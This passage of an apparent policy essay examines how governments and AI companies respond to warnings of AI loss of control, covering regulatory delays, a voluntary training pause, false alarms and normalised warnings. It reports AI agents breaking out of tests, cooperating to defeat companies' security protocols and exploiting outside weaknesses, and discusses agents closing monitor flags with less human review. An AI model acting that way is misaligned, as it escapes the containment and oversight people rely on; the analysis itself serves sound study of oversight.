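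By then, almost five months had passed since Hugging Face's disclosure. If METR is right that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, the company would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than nine months. The Commission may not have been slow for a regulator, since regulators have to gather evidence that will hold up in court. But a process that takes this long would be useless against a danger that arrives within a few months of the first warning.

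The Commission might also lack the authority to act. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the breakouts happened in tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Whether the Act applies may depend partly on which of the models the companies had already released.

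California's government changed its position after the incidents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom revived the idea of a "kill switch" in September, two years after vetoing a bill that contained one. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. Clear incidents can therefore create political will that forecasts did not. Even then, the state took two months to order a study of the problem and two more to produce recommendations.

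People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, note that the AI safety community largely saw them as a crisis for alignment, and look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity experts. The disagreement affects the response, because better sandboxes should solve a security problem but might contain misaligned models only until the models become more capable.

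Vague language makes a warning harder to recognise and act on. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as human and obscures the important issues. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses the word but distinguishes four kinds of activity. Breaking into a system and breaking out of one have both happened, while a full escape and infiltration by an insider remain hypothetical. He worries that people who confuse these will overreact in some ways and underreact in others. For example, they might spend heavily on stronger sandboxes but ignore agents that already have an employee's permissions.

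### A six-week delay

AI companies could respond faster than governments because they don't need to pass a law. By September, researchers were calling for a slowdown, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on developers to "pace the frontier". On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

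In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The small effect is unsurprising because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and a delay at one company does not slow the others. If several companies had stopped together, they would probably have postponed dangerous capabilities for longer.

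Besides postponing dangerous capabilities, the six-week delay might prevent a breakout that a later start alone would not, if engineers used the time to close a weakness like the one in OpenAI's software store. But the delay is weak evidence that warnings lead to action, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. It shows that a leading developer can voluntarily postpone a large training run, but not that the developer would do so for long or when a rival was about to overtake it.

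### How warnings lose their force

False alarms are the most familiar problem. Suppose a government checks an indicator every month, and each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84%. Officials who had responded to a false alarm would probably be slower to respond to the next warning. They could wait for two independent indicators to agree, which would reduce the three-year chance to about 9%. But if each indicator detected 80% of real dangers, both would detect only 64% of them.

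People can also get used to real warnings. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing seven astronauts, after hot gas burned through the seals in one of its boosters. The designers had not expected the seals to erode, but when engineers found erosion after earlier flights, managers did not ground the shuttle. They argued that gas had eroded a seal by at most a third of its radius, which left a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that erosion was a sign that something was wrong, so nobody could infer safety from it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this way of getting used to warnings the normalisation of deviance.

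The same thing could happen with AI. Tkeshelashvili says in the institute's *Q&A* that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in real use as "glitches". By November, California was referring to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Some officials might find that number alarming, but others might conclude that the world could survive more breakouts because it had already survived dozens. That would be the shuttle managers' mistake if luck had ended some of the incidents. In AISI's case, for instance, a volunteer happened to reject the malicious code.

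The shuttle managers replaced a threshold of no erosion with one that their flights had already met. A company can do much the same without changing the threshold if it is hard to measure. With Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research, for example, a company that wanted more time could keep finding reasons to prefer the lower estimates. That would be harder if an outsider made the measurement and the company and the outsider had agreed beforehand what would follow from each result.

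Companies may also improve the number they report without improving what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a regulator tracks the average time a company takes to resolve flags from its monitors, and people spend ten hours on each of 1,000 flags. The company then lets AI agents close the 900 easiest flags in a minute each. The average falls to about one hour, although the 100 hardest flags take as long as before and people now see far less of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report separately the flags that agents resolve. Regulators would still have to keep checking for new ways companies could make the figures look better.

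### The costs of acting early

Some people think governments should wait for better evidence, and acting early can do harm. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early could entrench policies that don't work and acting too late could leave society exposed to serious harm. When he vetoed the 2024 bill, Newsom similarly warned that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A mistaken shutdown would also hurt people who relied on the model, and a company that paused over a false alarm might lose its lead to a less careful one.

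One can make the trade-off explicit. A response is worth its cost if

*p × r × L > C*

Here *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *r* is how much the response would reduce the chance of disaster if the danger is real, *L* is the loss from a disaster and *C* is the cost of responding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause costs $20 billion, a disaster would cost $5 trillion, and the pause would reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. Officials should then order the pause if they think the danger is more than 4% likely to be real. If the pause would reduce the chance by only one percentage point, the threshold would be 40%.

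The formula is less helpful for human extinction, because *L* becomes so large that almost any alarm would justify almost any response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. That seems right for deciding whether to monitor the risk, but it doesn't follow that every alarm would justify shutting down a company.

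The harm done by false alarms is a better reason to match the response to the strength of the evidence than to wait. A weak signal can justify searching old test records or hiring 20 more people to read flagged transcripts, because both are inexpensive. An emergency shutdown needs much stronger evidence. GovAI presents SB 53 as a modest early step of this kind, since it is meant to produce evidence for later policies.

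Waiting also makes some responses more expensive. If firms came to depend on a model for ten times as much work, pausing it might cost $200 billion instead of $20 billion. Officials who would have paused it when they thought the danger was 4% likely would then need to think it was 40% likely.
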